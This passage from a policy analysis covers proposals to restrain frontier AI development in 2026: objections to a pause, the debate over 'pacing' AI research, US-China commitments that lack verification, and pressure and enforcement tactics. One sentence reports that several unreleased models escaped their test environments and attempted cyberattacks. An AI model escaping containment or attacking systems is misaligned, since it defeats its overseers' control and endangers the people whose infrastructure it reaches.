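Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and having them rent computing from cloud companies instead. That would make chips easier to track, but universities and small businesses would depend even more on a few large companies. Five American companies already own 71% of the world's AI compute. A ban on new models could also protect the owners of the best existing models from competition. An international body that decided which research to permit would have great power over science and industry.

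Surveillance is another objection. Inspectors would enter private buildings, where they could see evidence of customers' work, and governments would track researchers. National law may limit this surveillance. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a warrant if a company refuses entry. It also lets the president block an inspection on national security grounds, a right the convention does not give governments. Congress might insist on similar exceptions in an AI treaty, and China could then demand the same.

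The lost benefits could be large, because nobody knows what medical or scientific advances later models would bring. Barnett expects opposition to grow as people come to depend on AI and investors put money into it expecting it to improve. He also expects companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps use their own systems to influence public opinion. Letting people keep using existing models would reduce the immediate loss, but it would not replace the advances hoped for from later ones.

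Public opinion could also move towards limits. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that voters from both parties opposed unrestricted data-centre growth in the November midterm elections. Their opposition doesn't show support for a treaty, since many of the complaints were about noise and pollution.

### The pacing debate

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. In September, after several unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also called for slower development.

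Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the fullest case for slowing AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it.

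Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and advances at a fraction r of its rival's speed. Its lead lasts:

L ÷ (1 − r) months

US government testers put one leading Chinese model about six months behind American models and another about eight, so slowing down alone would gain limited time. With an eight-month lead, American companies could stop for eight months or work at half speed for 16 before China caught up.

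In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any US lead over China would feel large enough. She asked people in Washington how far ahead would be sufficient, and none had a clear answer. She thinks many claims about Chinese advantages are based on ambitions rather than achievements, and that the resulting anxiety could justify postponing regulation indefinitely. If she is right, widening the lead won't make an agreement more likely.

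On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord sets no limit on training, and the Chinese government is unlikely to trust an auditor working for an American company.

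### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first session in September, even while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

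At their second summit, later that month, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an American AI agent accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor asking whether the text even defines an "incident". The channel was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

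The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

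| Commitment | Made by | What it covers | Verification announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators inside each company | By the evaluators; none between governments |
| White House Accord, September | Six American companies | Internal controls | By an outside auditor; voluntary |
| Incident channel, September | United States and China | Warnings about AI incidents | None |
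| AI dialogue, September | United States and China | Discussion of risks and benefits | None |
| "Joint guardrails", November | United States and China | Not yet specified | None |
| Human control of military AI, November | United States and China | Major military decisions | None |

None of the commitments between the two governments therefore includes a way to verify it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor that understanding. Compliance would be especially hard to check, because inspectors would need to see how armed forces make decisions in a crisis.

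The public positions of the US and Chinese governments allow for more talks but not obviously for inspections. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Bessent says that cooperation won't stop either country from seeking an advantage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the November meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

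Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, twelve Chinese and Western experts published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). It discusses how to turn broad aims into checkable claims and describes three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing. The paper doesn't commit either government to anything, but it shows that experts from both sides can discuss verification in detail. IFP recommends that the US government use the official dialogue to do the same.

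### Pressure and punishment

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept an agreement to slow down that would leave it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Tighter chip restrictions would be one way to apply this pressure. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, a credible threat would make refusal worse for China. This approach addresses a weakness in proposals that assume both sides want restraint.

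China can retaliate, however. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against new American chip restrictions in November. China could also renew its restrictions on exports of rare earths or of minerals such as gallium and germanium. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so a new threat could restart the wider dispute.

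Chip sales may also be becoming a weaker way to put pressure on China. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind. KJZZ also reports a split within the US government, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favour of selling American chips to China and Bessent taking a harder line.

A bigger problem is that pressure might get China to sign without making it want to comply. A government that signed reluctantly would have more reason to cheat, so inspectors would need more access, but the pressure would have made the government less willing to grant it. The United States would also have to convince China that complying would end the pressure.

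Any agreement also needs a credible response to violations. Barnett writes that governments might, in extreme cases, have to use military force to stop a forbidden project, and that leaders may be unwilling to commit to this. He expects leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies to be worried enough to act against others. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

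Under the agreement described in War on the Rocks, the two governments would decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what would follow. This would save time, which matters because a site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP about a month after its operator expelled the inspectors. The governments would still be tempted to call a serious breach minor.
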